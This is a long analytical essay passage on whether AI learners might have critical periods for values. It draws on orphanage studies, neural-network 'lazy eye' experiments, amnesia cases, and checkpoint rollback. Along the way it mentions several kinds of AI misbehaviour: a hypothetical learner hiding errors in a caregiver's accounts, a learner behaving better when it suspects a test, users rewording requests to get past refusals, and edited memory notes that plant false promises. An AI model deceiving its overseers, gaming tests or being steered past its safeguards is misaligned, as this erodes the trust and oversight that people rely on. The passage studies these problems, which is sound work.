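If a learner grows up without something it needed, such as a caregiver who stayed, its developers may hope to supply it later. With people this sometimes fails. A baby with a cataract gets only a blurred picture from that eye. If surgeons remove the cataract late, the eye may still see poorly because the brain never learned to use it, a condition called amblyopia, or lazy eye. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) report in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* that uncorrected eye defects in early childhood leave about one adult in fifty with amblyopia.

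Vision has a sensitive period, when experience matters more than it does later. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* explains that scientists call such a period critical if missing an experience during it permanently destroys an ability. Researchers can find when such a period starts and ends in kittens by temporarily closing one eye at different ages. They can't deprive babies of affection as an experiment, but conditions in Romania's orphanages came close to that.

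### The Bucharest trial

In April 2001, researchers began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. They recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from the city's six institutions for young children. They drew names from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families they had found and trained, and the rest stayed where they were. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that 72 children of the same age who had never lived in an institution served as a comparison group.

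The random draw matters because foster parents might otherwise choose healthier children. After the draw, though, the researchers let the authorities move children as they normally would, and by about age twelve the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Many of the children assigned to stay in institutions had found families by then. So the trial partly compares getting a family early with getting one late, and it probably understates the harm of never getting one.

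*Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that children who moved from an institution to a foster family before 24 months were more likely to become securely attached than those who moved later. The trial chose at random which children got a foster family, but the age at which they moved depended on how old they were when the trial began. A child who moved at 28 months had usually spent longer in the institution than one who moved at 12 months. The harm could therefore come from missing family care during a particular period of development or from spending more months in the institution.

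Some effects of the institutions largely went away. In the children who got foster care, the electrical activity of the brain had returned to normal by the twelve-year follow-up, as the title of *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* indicates. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* covers the follow-up at sixteen. Recovery in thinking was incomplete. At four and a half, the foster children had improved but still scored well below children who had never lived in an institution, according to *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?*

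Foster care did not improve every outcome. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care* reports that the foster group later had a higher average body mass index and larger waists than the group that stayed in institutions. The later results also come from fewer people. Only 89 of the original 136 took part in the language tests at about eighteen that *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability* describes.

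### Six months in an orphanage

After Romania's government fell in 1989, families in the UK adopted children from its orphanages. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of them, along with 52 children adopted within the UK who had not suffered deprivation. Most of the Romanian children had entered an orphanage in their first weeks or months and stayed for up to 43 months. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* reports that they had too little food, hardly any social contact and almost no toys, and were confined to cots.

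The length of each child's stay was not randomly assigned this time, but historical events had some of the same effect. *Do natural experiments have an important future* points out that virtually no children left the orphanages before the government fell, so how long a child stayed depended mainly on when it was born, not on whether it seemed healthy or charming enough to adopt.

*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that the harm jumped at about six months in an orphanage, rather than growing steadily with each month, and that children who had stayed for less time were largely unaffected. Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues (2017), in *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation*, followed the adoptees into adulthood. Those who had stayed longer than six months still had more autistic-type symptoms,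 attention problems, emotional problems and indiscriminate friendliness, despite many years in fairly comfortable homes, but they no longer showed more cognitive impairment.

The jump at six months could mean that a sensitive period for human company opens at that age, or that babies can tolerate about six months of deprivation at any age. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because nearly all the children entered the institutions soon after birth, so those who stayed longest were also the oldest when they left. King's College London, which announced the adult results, acknowledged that the study could not determine whether such a sensitive period exists. The Bucharest trial can't determine this either, because its youngest children were already six months old when it began.

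The newest follow-up, *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), traces changes between age eleven and the early twenties. IQ scores tended to rise over those years, though participants took a different test as adults, while attention problems hardly changed on average. People who had received psychological therapy or special help at school before eleven improved more in all four areas tracked: autistic symptoms, attention, friendliness and IQ.

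The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems that later help can repair a bad start. The children with more autistic symptoms got more help, and people with extreme scores tend to get less extreme ones later whether or not anyone helps them. The researchers say they can't show that the help caused the improvement.

One problem, depression and anxiety, got worse with time. It mostly appeared late, so a doctor who examined the children at eleven could have missed it. *Why does early childhood deprivation increase the risk for depression and anxiety* traces it to early deprivation, which led to attention and social problems in childhood. These led to unemployment and poor friendships in early adulthood, which in turn led to low mood.

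### Friendliness and callousness

IQ and attention are weak evidence of whether someone is good, but two other outcomes are more relevant. One is what psychologists call disinhibited social engagement, which resembles the behaviour of the London nursery children. Researchers in the adoptee study assessed it by asking parents whether their child was too friendly with strangers, intrusive, or unaware of social boundaries. The behaviour eased a little on average between age eleven and adulthood but remained more common among those who had spent over six months in an orphanage.

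Callousness is closer still, since it means a lack of guilt and of concern for other people's feelings. The review *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that people who have lived in foster care or institutions score higher for it on average than the general population. The studies it covers rarely measured people before they entered care, so some of the difference may come from whatever led to their placement.

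The Bucharest trial avoids that problem. At twelve, children with and without foster care had similar average callousness scores, but those without it were about seven times as likely to score above the cut-off for high callousness. That ratio must rest on a small number of children. Among boys, the benefit of foster care seemed to come from caregivers responding to the child's distress, not from their general warmth. This is a useful clue for developers, but it applies only if the learner has drives that can make it distressed.

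All these studies are limited as guides to an upbringing. The orphanages deprived children of food, talk, touch, toys and lasting caregivers all at once, so nobody can tell which deprivation caused which harm. Also, if hunger caused much of the harm, that part of the evidence doesn't apply to a learner without a body, which can't go hungry.

The other weakness is that evidence of harm from bad care doesn't show that good care produces good values. Many people who had devoted parents and secure attachments as children have gone on to commit fraud. The Romanian studies suggest that a child needs some minimum of care to develop normally, but they don't show what beyond that minimum would make the child honest.

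### Can a network get a lazy eye?

Sensitive periods in the brain close partly through chemistry that an artificial network lacks. Achille and colleagues tested whether such networks could have sensitive periods anyway. They trained networks to recognise objects in photographs 32 pixels square. At first they blurred each picture by shrinking it to 8 pixels square and enlarging it again, which removed fine detail much as a cataract does. Later they switched to sharp pictures and trained for 160 more epochs, or passes through the whole collection. Every network therefore saw as many sharp pictures as a network trained only on sharp ones.

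If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors. A 40-epoch blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, and almost none late in training. The curve of harm against the blur's starting point looks a lot like one from kittens that had an eye closed for ten to twelve days at various ages.

Not every early deprivation had this effect. Networks that began with upside-down pictures or wrong labels recovered quickly once the researchers corrected them. Pure visual noise did lasting harm, but less than blur, because a network learns from blurred pictures that the world has no fine detail but learns nothing about pictures from noise. Animals raised in complete darkness likewise keep their sensitive period open for longer than animals raised in light.

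Achille and colleagues explain the result using the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's answers change when its weights are changed slightly. It roughly indicates the strength of the network's connections. It rises sharply early in training and then falls, and the harm done by blur rises and falls with it. A network that sees only blurred pictures comes to depend on its top layer and memorises answers case by case. If the pictures sharpen early enough, the network shifts the work back to its middle layers, where a network trained on sharp pictures does it. If they sharpen later, it keeps relying on its top layer, however long training continues.

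The effect of early deprivation also depends on the network's design. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) imitates lazy eye more closely, by feeding the left and right parts of each picture to a network through separate pathways. The longer an early blur lasted, the worse the network's final performance was, and networks with more layers showed more permanent damage.

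### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, whatever it saw early on. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, about the simplest kind, and sometimes worse. A simulated ant learned to walk, then lost the skill even though the ground stayed the same, and further training could not teach it to walk efficiently again.

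Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random values at every step. Networks treated this way kept learning for as long as the researchers tested them. At the time, developers in industry who had a lot of new data usually discarded the old network and trained another from scratch.

Language models have the same weakness, though it takes longer to show. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models on eight languages in rotation. After each round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Models of every size they tried eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. Bigger models lasted longer, but doubling a model's size let it train only about three-quarters longer before the decline began. By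 their formula, a model with a billion weights would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens.

The measured effects in language models were small, often about one percent. But a brain-like AGI would keep learning throughout its life, so a slow decline could still add up. By the time developers tried to supply a missing experience, the learner might have become bad at learning from experience in general. Continual backpropagation, which resets units that the network hardly uses, could help with that. But it might not undo the effects of an early blur, because the problem may be in the units the network uses most.

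### When should a language model meet its values?

Learning from blurred photographs is very different from learning honesty, but Aydin and colleagues, who proposed "model raising", suggested that something similar might hold for values, and that the window for deep alignment may have closed before developers begin their usual corrections. In 2026 three groups tested when a language model should first be trained on text about good behaviour, and their results disagree.

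In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the results least favourable to an early window. During the initial training of models with 6.9 billion weights, they added invented documents about AI systems that faced temptations, such as avoiding shutdown, and behaved well. At the end of this stage, a model trained without the documents picked the bad option in 45% of test questions, and a model trained with them did so in 9%. Another model got the documents only in the final 1% of the stage. After the usual chatbot training, it picked the bad option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. The late model therefore got most of the benefit from only about a tenth as many of the documents.

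In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), including Aydin, found a much bigger advantage in starting early. They had a language model follow a list of principles to write short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the training documents. They trained one model with these reflections throughout and another with the same reflections only at the end. They then gave both models moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available.

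The model that started seeing the reflections early put truthfulness and justice first, while the one that started late put learning and creativity first, as did models that had never seen them. The late starter also chose risky actions more often than the early one, by about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion weights and 19 for models with 3 billion, which had also read five times as much text. Starting late was still enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

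The best time to introduce safety material may also depend on how developers use the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced refusals and explanations of why certain material is harmful at the beginning of training, after 20% of it, or after 60%. When the models generated text normally, those given the material after 20% or 60% were usually the safest. When the researchers discarded any continuation that the model itself would flag as harmful, starting at the beginning worked best. Before chatbot training, models that had read only harmless text, without the refusals and explanations, were the least safe.

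The Tice and Minder groups may disagree because they measured different things. Tice and colleagues wrote documents about situations close to those in many of the test questions, and a model can probably learn that sort of lesson at any time. Minder and colleagues tested whether a model applied a set of principles to new situations, which may take longer to learn. But both groups used models that are small by current standards and could not repeat their runs many times, so chance may explain some of the disagreement.

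Even Minder's result doesn't show a critical period. Achille and colleagues kept training their network on sharp pictures long after the blur ended, and it still didn't recover. Minder's late model, by contrast, got only as many reflections as the early one. A more informative test would give it five or ten times as many. If it then caught up, the result would show only that values take less training to teach early.

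Values taught early also weakened with later training. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models further on chemistry lessons, all of them behaved worse, although the ones taught values early still behaved better than the others. Mixing in a few thousand of the old safety examples, about 5% of the new material, restored most of what the models had lost. For a learner that keeps training, repeating old lessons regularly may matter as much as teaching them early.

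### How far does the comparison with children go?

When a kitten or a neural network learns to see, early stages of processing learn to pick out edges and textures, and later stages build on them. Experimenters who degrade the visual input, restore it and measure the lasting effect get curves of similar shape for both. Achille and colleagues conclude that sensitive periods can arise from the way a layered system learns, without a chemical clock. A brain-like AGI would also learn in layers, so its developers should expect some sensitive periods even if they don't design any.

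Developers would have more control over sensitive periods than parents do. Achille and colleagues lengthened a network's sensitive period by increasing weight decay, a standard setting that keeps the weights small. A developer who wanted a longer early childhood could look for similar settings, or leave out any counterpart to whatever chemistry closes the period in a brain.

With values, the comparison between children and language models at present rests mostly on the word "early". A Romanian baby lacked a person who came when it cried, while a language model that starts late lacks some paragraphs of text. The model's test score is the share of multiple-choice questions in which it prefers the wrong answer, which has little in common with running up to strangers or feeling no guilt. The two results may still turn out to have the same cause.

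Networks recovered from the upside-down pictures because the pictures still contained all the detail, and only its arrangement was wrong. By analogy, a future learner that grew up with odd rules, such as never accepting gifts, might adapt easily once somebody explained the usual ones. It might do worse if its first caregivers had reacted so vaguely that it never learned to tell one person's feelings from another's, since everything it learned later about people would depend on that ability. Nobody has tested this in any system.

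### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

If a network's sensitive period depends on its weights and training settings, developers could reopen it by restoring both from a checkpoint, a remedy no surgeon has. They could take a network trained on blurred pictures for 100 epochs, return it to its state at epoch 10, and train it on sharp ones. Researchers already do something like this for convenience. Tice and colleagues started one of their late models from a saved copy of an ordinary one, avoiding most of a training run that takes about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics chip.

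Rolling the learner back to an earlier age erases everything it has learned since. Suppose it has lived through twenty years in the 215-day upbringing described earlier, and its developers trace a fault to something that happened when it was three. Going back to that age would discard seventeen years. If the caregivers' 5,000 hours are spread evenly over the twenty years, replacing the lost ones would take 4,250 hours of care over about six months. At $45 an hour, the wages would come to about $190,000, which is cheap for an AI company. Developers could reuse the books and videos from the lost years, but not the conversations, because the caregivers were responding to the version of the learner that the rollback discarded.

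The harder part is knowing how far back to go. The developers need the last checkpoint from before the fault began, because a later one would keep the fault and a much earlier one would lose good years. With a checkpoint for each year and a reliable test, they could find the right one in about five tries by testing the middle one and halving the range each time.

But early damage may not show up in any test the developers can give a young learner. Many of the Romanian adoptees' emotional problems appeared only in adulthood, and the full damage from blurring a network's early training images shows only after the network has had every chance to recover. To find out whether the checkpoint from age four is sound, the developers may have to start a copy from it and raise that copy well for sixteen more years of its life. They could save time by raising copies from several checkpoints at once,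 but they would have to pay for all of them. If even the copy from the first checkpoint turns out callous, the innate drives or the new upbringing is probably also at fault, and going back won't help until the developers change one or the other.

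## What survives when the learner forgets or is rolled back?

Rolling a learner back to an earlier checkpoint removes good lessons along with the fault. Developers who only want it to forget something, such as a user's medical history, could use a memory wipe, which leaves the weights unchanged. The learner that hid an error in its caregiver's accounts might keep its new honesty after a memory wipe, but not after a rollback to 1 May.

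People with amnesia give some idea of what a memory wipe would leave behind, though nobody has ever undergone a rollback. An injury can erase a person's memory of the past month, but it can't return the rest of the brain to how it was a month ago.

### What amnesia takes away

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which is memory of particular events, from semantic memory, which is general knowledge. Recalling a wet weekend in Paris uses episodic memory, while knowing that Paris is in France uses semantic memory. Episodic memory depends on the hippocampus. *No evidence that ‘fast-mapping’ benefits novel learning in healthy Older adults* describes a theory in which the hippocampus learns quickly and other parts of the cortex learn slowly, and this difference limits interference between competing associations.

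A person with a damaged hippocampus can therefore still learn some things. *Like a rolling stone*, an article on psychotherapy for amnesic patients, explains that even people with profound amnesia can learn the emotional value of an experience and act on it. In a case from 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède pricked an amnesic woman with a pin hidden in his hand. She later refused to shake hands with him, though she couldn't remember the pinprick.

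The patient known as K.C. comes closest to a memory wipe. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed almost all of his hippocampus. In *Memory as Social Glue*, Davidson, Drouin and colleagues (2012) report that he could no longer relive events from any part of his life, but kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident. He was polite, cooperative and friendly, and had no trouble working out what other people thought and felt. But he had changed from a thrill-seeking extrovert into a quiet, reserved man. The accident also damaged other parts of his brain, so memory loss may not explain this change.

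Deleting a learner's memory files would leave its machinery for making and using memories intact, unlike a brain injury from a motorcycle accident. Amnesic patients have lost some of that machinery, and they are often worse at imagining the future as a result. A learner could start forming new memories right after a wipe, so judging by these patients may lead us to overestimate the harm. We could also underestimate it, because many patients remember a good deal of their earlier life, and a wipe could remove all of a learner's memories.

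### Preferring the good man

Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, studied people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that usually follows years of heavy drinking. The patients saw photographs of two men and heard invented life stories that made one man seem good and the other bad. According to *The Role of Forgetting in Undermining Good Intentions*, the good man had, for example, saved someone's life, and the bad man had abused his wife. About twenty days later, the patients remembered almost nothing of the stories, but 78% preferred the good man.

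The patients rated the two men less extremely than people with normal memories did. In another experiment, the patients came to like melodies they had heard before as much as other people did, although they were much worse at recognising them. So a liking that comes from familiarity may survive amnesia intact, while one based on what a person has done survives in a weaker form.

Moods can also outlast the memory of what caused them. For *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010) showed sad and funny film clips to five people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports the results. Five to ten minutes after a clip, people with normal memories recalled six to eight times as many details as the patients, some of whom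 recalled none. But all five patients still felt the emotion half an hour later. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and stayed sad for well over half an hour without remembering anything about them.

The sadness lasted longer in the patients than in the others. Feinstein suggested that they couldn't deal with the feeling because they didn't know where it came from. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, was disappointed that the researchers hadn't tested this by telling the patients why they were sad.

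Developers might want to wipe a learner's memory out of kindness. Suppose a user shouts at the learner for an hour and the developers delete the record that evening. If the shouting has already changed the learner's weights, it may stay nervous around people who resemble that user and have no way to find out why, so telling it what happened might be kinder than deleting the record.

### Do patients keep their own morals?

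Preferring a good man doesn't make someone good, but the best-known amnesic patient, H.M., also seemed to have good values of his own. He lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* quotes Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, as saying that he had "beliefs, desires and values that are always present". She thought he was courteous and altruistic and held himself to high moral standards. He told her he was glad that what his surgeon had learned from him had helped others.

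McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested moral judgement more formally by giving fifty short scenarios to five men with damage to the hippocampus and eleven men without it. Some scenarios offered a selfish reason for doing something terrible, such as leaving an injured hiker by the road because his blood would ruin the car's leather seats. The patients refused every time. In the hardest scenarios, the only way to save several people was to kill one. The patients agreed to do so 34% of the time, and the men without damage agreed 65% of the time.

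The men with normal memories said they had pictured the scene and its consequences, and many worked out rules for when killing might be excusable. The patients mostly went by what felt wrong, and their skin showed stronger signs of emotional arousal. By contrast, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps bring emotion into decisions, tend to accept killing in these scenarios, and did so about 70% of the time in an earlier study. The amnesic patients had kept their horror of hurting people, but seem to have lost some of their ability to weigh it against other considerations.

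Relatives told McCormick and colleagues that the patients' personalities had changed too, and that they had become more dependent, withdrawn and easily overwhelmed. In studies reviewed in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, amnesic patients reported less empathy than other people, and attempts to arouse their empathy didn't make them behave more helpfully. They also changed their opinion of a stranger much more than other people did after learning of one good or bad act. The reviewers think this happens because the patients can't weigh the act against other experiences. A learner might likewise judge a caregiver of ten years by what she did this morning if its developers had deleted all its earlier memories.

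Bad character can survive amnesia as well as good. *When Do Korsakoff Patients Justify Immoral Behaviors?* compared twenty Korsakoff patients with twenty healthy people and found that the patients reasoned less well about moral questions, especially about their own conduct. Their readiness to justify immoral acts was linked to how delinquent they had been before the illness. Korsakoff's syndrome often damages more than memory, so their poorer reasoning may not come from forgetting. But deleting a dishonest learner's memories of past frauds probably won't make it honest.

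Frontotemporal dementia is roughly the reverse of amnesia. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, patients keep much of their memory but lose empathy and break social rules they used to follow, and about half behave in sociopathic ways. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* adds that they often judge accidental harm as if it were intentional, yet see nothing wrong with failed attempts to harm someone.

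Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, asked 248 relatives and friends of patients, mostly spouses, how much the patient still seemed like the same person underneath. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease, and 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Change in moral traits was by far the best predictor of whether a patient seemed like a different person. With other symptoms held constant, each standard deviation of moral change was associated with 0.73 standard deviations of change in perceived identity. Language loss had a small effect, and amnesia had no measurable effect.

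The relatives rated moral change on fifteen traits but amnesia with a single question, so the study may have underestimated the effect of amnesia. A wife who already feels she lives with a stranger may also rate her husband's morals more harshly. Still, the result suggests how a caregiver might react to the two operations. She would probably feel she was dealing with the same learner if it forgot their conversation about the accounts but still admitted its mistakes. She might feel she was dealing with a different one if it remembered the conversation perfectly but had started lying again.

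### Can character form without memories?

H.M., K.C. and the Korsakoff patients all became amnesic as adults. Their cases show that character can largely survive without episodic memory once it has formed. Developers would also want to know whether character can form without it, for example in a learner whose records they delete every night from the beginning.

Davidson and colleagues studied a woman known as H.C., who probably went short of oxygen when she was a week old and never developed normal episodic memory. At 23 she had average intelligence and had finished an ordinary high school and a year of college. People with this kind of early damage often gain fairly normal general knowledge, apparently because slower learning in the cortex can supply much of it. Davidson and colleagues describe H.C. as agreeable, even-tempered and talkative, though she usually told stories she had told before.

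H.C. had seven close relationships, about as many as other women her age, and was engaged to be married. K.C. had made no new close friends in the thirty years after his accident. D.A., a man who became amnesic after a brain infection in 1993, had made one close friend in about twenty years. Davidson and colleagues suggest that H.C. did better because people with early damage often have milder amnesia, nobody had to get used to a change in her, and her family worked hard to give her chances to meet people.

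So a pleasant and sociable character can apparently form in someone who can't recall the events that shaped it. H.C. is only one person, however, and nobody reported testing her honesty. Her family could also remember events for her. If a learner's caregivers changed every few months and its developers deleted its records each night, nobody would be left who knew how it had become the way it was.

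### Three days for one swear word

A rollback also removes the slow learning that events leave behind, which H.C. kept. In Chiang's novella, the digient Lolly swears when Blue Gamma is about to put its digients on sale and has no time to repeat weeks of training. Stefan's loudest outburst was three days earlier, so a co-founder gambles that the milder ones before it made no impression and orders a three-day rollback. He includes all the digients, in case the others picked up the word too.

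That same day, the digients had discovered they could roll down a hill. Jax stopped almost at once on his first try, practised until he could get all the way down, and ran to Ana to ask whether she had watched. Ana still remembers this after the rollback, but Jax has been returned to a state from before it happened.

A parent would probably have told Lolly that the word was rude, and she might have learned that some words upset people. The rollback removes the word without teaching her anything about it, so she would be just as ready to repeat it the next time Stefan banged his knee. The company seems to know this, because it sets up software to listen for swearing and orders a rollback whenever a trainer curses again. A learner whose developers reversed every mistake would reach adulthood with no memory of its mistakes and no practice at putting them right.

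Later in the novella, some digients quarrel and, understandably, ask to be rolled back to a time before the quarrel. Rolling back both sides would treat them equally, but it would leave the cause of the disagreement in place, and since neither would remember what the other had said, they might well have the same quarrel again. They would also lose the chance to learn that a friendship can survive a quarrel. If their owner rolled back only one of them, the other would still have a grievance against a friend who no longer remembered what had happened.

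### What only the caregiver remembers

Rolling back the learner doesn't erase its caregiver's memory. Suppose the developers return the learner to 1 May because of an unrelated fault. The caregiver remembers what it did after that date, so she knows that it will probably hide an error in her accounts, and it doesn't know that she knows. It trusts her as much as before, but she has started checking the figures twice. If it notices, it may reasonably conclude that she is suspicious by nature.

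Friends of amnesic patients have a version of this problem. Davidson and colleagues give the example of a patient who asks after a friend's father and has to be told that he died last year. But patients often know that their memory is bad and can make allowances for what other people seem to know. After a rollback, the learner has no sign that anything is missing unless somebody tells it or it looks at a calendar.

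The caregiver could also take advantage of what she remembers. In the film *Groundhog Day* (1993), a man who relives the same day finds out what a woman likes to drink and what she likes to toast, then presents her tastes as his own the next time. Similarly, a caregiver who has seen which argument finally persuaded the learner to apologise could open with that argument after a rollback, and the learner would think that she understood it unusually well. Even if she meant well, she would be getting its agreement by a method it couldn't see, while hoping it would learn not to treat people that way.

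Rollback would also discourage apologies. Suppose the caregiver wrongly accuses the learner of moving money, then discovers her mistake and feels ashamed. She can apologise, or she can ask the developers to reload that morning's checkpoint, which is quicker and much less embarrassing. After a reload, the accusation leaves no trace in the learner's memory or weights, so it does no harm. But the learner has missed seeing somebody it admires admit to being wrong, which may be one of the better ways to learn to do the same. If Approval Reward works as Byrnes hopes, the learner will copy its caregivers, who have less need to behave well when they can roll it back.

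A rollback complicates forgiveness when the learner is at fault. If the learner is restored to a point before it hid an error, it can't regret hiding it, because in its own history it hasn't done so. The caregiver can stay angry or forgive it, but she has to do so without its remorse, and most people find it easier to forgive someone who is sorry.

Punishment is even harder to justify, and the case for it differs between a memory wipe and a rollback. After a memory wipe, the disposition that led to the misconduct may still be there, so correcting the learner could do some good even if it didn't know what the correction was for, much as Claparède's patient learned to avoid his hand without knowing why. Whether the learner would deserve blame is a separate question. *The moral self and moral duties* leaves open whether people would hold someone less accountable for a crime if he lost his memories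 or his conscience. After a rollback, the caregiver would be punishing the learner for something it had only been shown to be likely to do. She would have good reason to keep it away from the accounts for a while, but no good reason to make it suffer.

### Sixty first times

Forgetting is a great advantage for testing. A parent who wants to know whether a child would keep a lost wallet can leave one on the stairs once, or perhaps twice, before the child becomes suspicious. Developers can give a learner the same temptation as many times as they like, because the learner won't remember the earlier tests.

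If it misbehaves with probability p each time, the probability that it does so at least once in n independent restarts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the learner hides the error in the accounts 5% of the time. The chance that it behaves well in all sixty restarts is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the developers have about a 95% chance of seeing the misconduct at least once. On average they would see it three times. If they ran the test only once, they would have a 95% chance of missing it.

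Sixty clean results don't rule out a learner that occasionally hides errors. If it hid them 1% of the time, sixty restarts would miss it 55% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching it, the developers would need roughly three divided by the rate, or about 300 restarts at 1% and about 30,000 at one in ten thousand. A 1% rate would still matter a great deal in a product with thousands of copies. If 10,000 copies each had one opportunity a day to hide an error, about a hundred would do so each day.

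The restarts also have to be independent. If the developers reload the same checkpoint with the same inputs and random numbers, they will see the same behaviour sixty times and learn nothing after the first. They have to vary something, such as the random numbers, the wording or the time of day. Even then, they find out only how the learner behaves in that kind of situation at that stage of its life. A few months of further learning could change the rate, and a learner that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

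The results are harder for the caregiver. Suppose the learner admits the error in 57 of the restarts and hides it in three, and she continues with one of the 57. That one did nothing wrong, but she knows the same learner could have lied to her that same afternoon, and its honesty now looks partly like luck. Perhaps every honest person would lie at a similar rate, but their friends and parents never see the figure, and most would probably prefer not to know it.

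The learner also loses something if it knows that this goes on. When the caregiver confides in it, it can't tell whether she means what she says or is repeating something she has already said forty times that day. It might behave well only as a precaution, which isn't the disposition she was hoping for.

Developers could avoid some of this by testing copies and leaving the original running, so that the learner the caregiver knows loses no memories. They could have strangers run the tests, and tell both the learner and the caregiver in advance that tests happen and what they are for. These measures would keep most of the statistical benefit. Developers would still have to resist keeping whichever restart they liked best. A later section discusses the problems that causes.

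### Agents that keep their memories in files

Many AI agents already store their memories outside their weights. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and co-authors put 25 characters run by a language model into a small simulated town. The software kept a list of each character's experiences in plain English. Before a character acted, the software showed the model entries that were recent, important or relevant. From time to time, the model also added more general conclusions about the character and its neighbours to the list. Commercial chatbots and coding assistants use a simpler version, saving notes from one session and reading them at the start of the next.

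The weights normally stay fixed while all this happens, so a memory wipe has almost the same effect as a rollback. Suppose a coding assistant deletes a folder it should have kept, and the user tells it to ask first in future. It saves a note and asks from then on. If someone deletes the note, the next session starts with the same weights as before the mistake, and the assistant is as likely to delete a folder without asking as it was then. Johnson and colleagues' patients kept a preference after losing the reasons for it, but the assistant keeps nothing unless the developers have used the conversation to train it in the meantime.

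Users can also roll back a conversation, since many chatbots let them edit an earlier message and continue from there. Someone who gets a refusal can go back and reword the request until it works, and the model will have no memory of refusing. Developers sometimes reset whole groups of copies to stop their values drifting apart.

Notes are also unreliable because anyone with access to the file can change them. An amnesic patient may believe a false story about his past, but a user who edits an assistant's notes can insert a promise the assistant never made, in what looks like its own words.

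Unlike these assistants, a brain-like learner would change its weights as it learned, but notes could still help it after a rollback. The caregiver could write it a letter explaining that it had once hidden an error, how she found out, and what they had agreed. The learner would then have the reason to be honest without the habit, which is the reverse of the Korsakoff patients' position. Children similarly rely on their parents to tell them what they were like at two, and they usually believe them. But children can also look at photographs, and they have relatives who would correct a false story. The learner would have only the letter, and files that its developers can edit.

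## Would copies share the same values or grow apart?

Whether copies of a learner turn out the same depends on when developers make them. If developers raise one learner and then copy it, all the copies start with the same memories, habits and values. If they make the copies before the upbringing begins, the copies share only their innate drives and starting weights, and each goes through its own childhood.

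Developers could give separately raised copies the same caregivers, books and rules. They would then be in much the same position as identical twins raised together, and researchers have spent decades measuring how different those twins become.

### How different are identical twins?

Twin researchers divide the variance of a trait, which measures how widely people differ in it, into three parts. The genetic part comes from differences in genes. The shared environment is whatever else makes children in the same family alike, such as their parents' income. The non-shared environment is whatever else makes them different, such as an illness only one of them had, and in practice it also includes measurement error.

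Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If a trait correlates at r₁ between identical twins and r₂ between fraternal twins, a simple version of the calculation is:

genetic share = 2(r₁ − r₂)

shared environment = 2r₂ − r₁

non-shared environment = 1 − r₁

With correlations of 0.5 and 0.25, genes account for half the variance, the shared environment for none, and the non-shared environment for the other half. Real results are often close to this. The blog post *Fifty years of twin studies* quotes a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits that covered nearly every published twin study. The meta-analysis put the average genetic share at 49% and found no sign of a substantial effect of shared environment. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* gives a figure of about 50% for altruism and empathy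 in adults.

Knafo and Spinath studied values directly in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, questioning 271 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven. Genes accounted for 34% of the variance in whether children preferred tradition and security to new experiences, and 49% of the variance in whether they put other people's welfare above their own success. The non-shared environment and measurement error accounted for all the rest.

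Copies that fork before childhood would have no genetic differences, so only the non-shared part would separate them, but that part is large. The typical gap between two people grows with the square root of the variance, so on the second measure identical twins from the same home would differ about 71% as much as two unrelated children. Some of this gap is noise, since a nine-year-old may answer a questionnaire differently a week later. If noise made up 30% of the variance, the figure would fall to about 55%.

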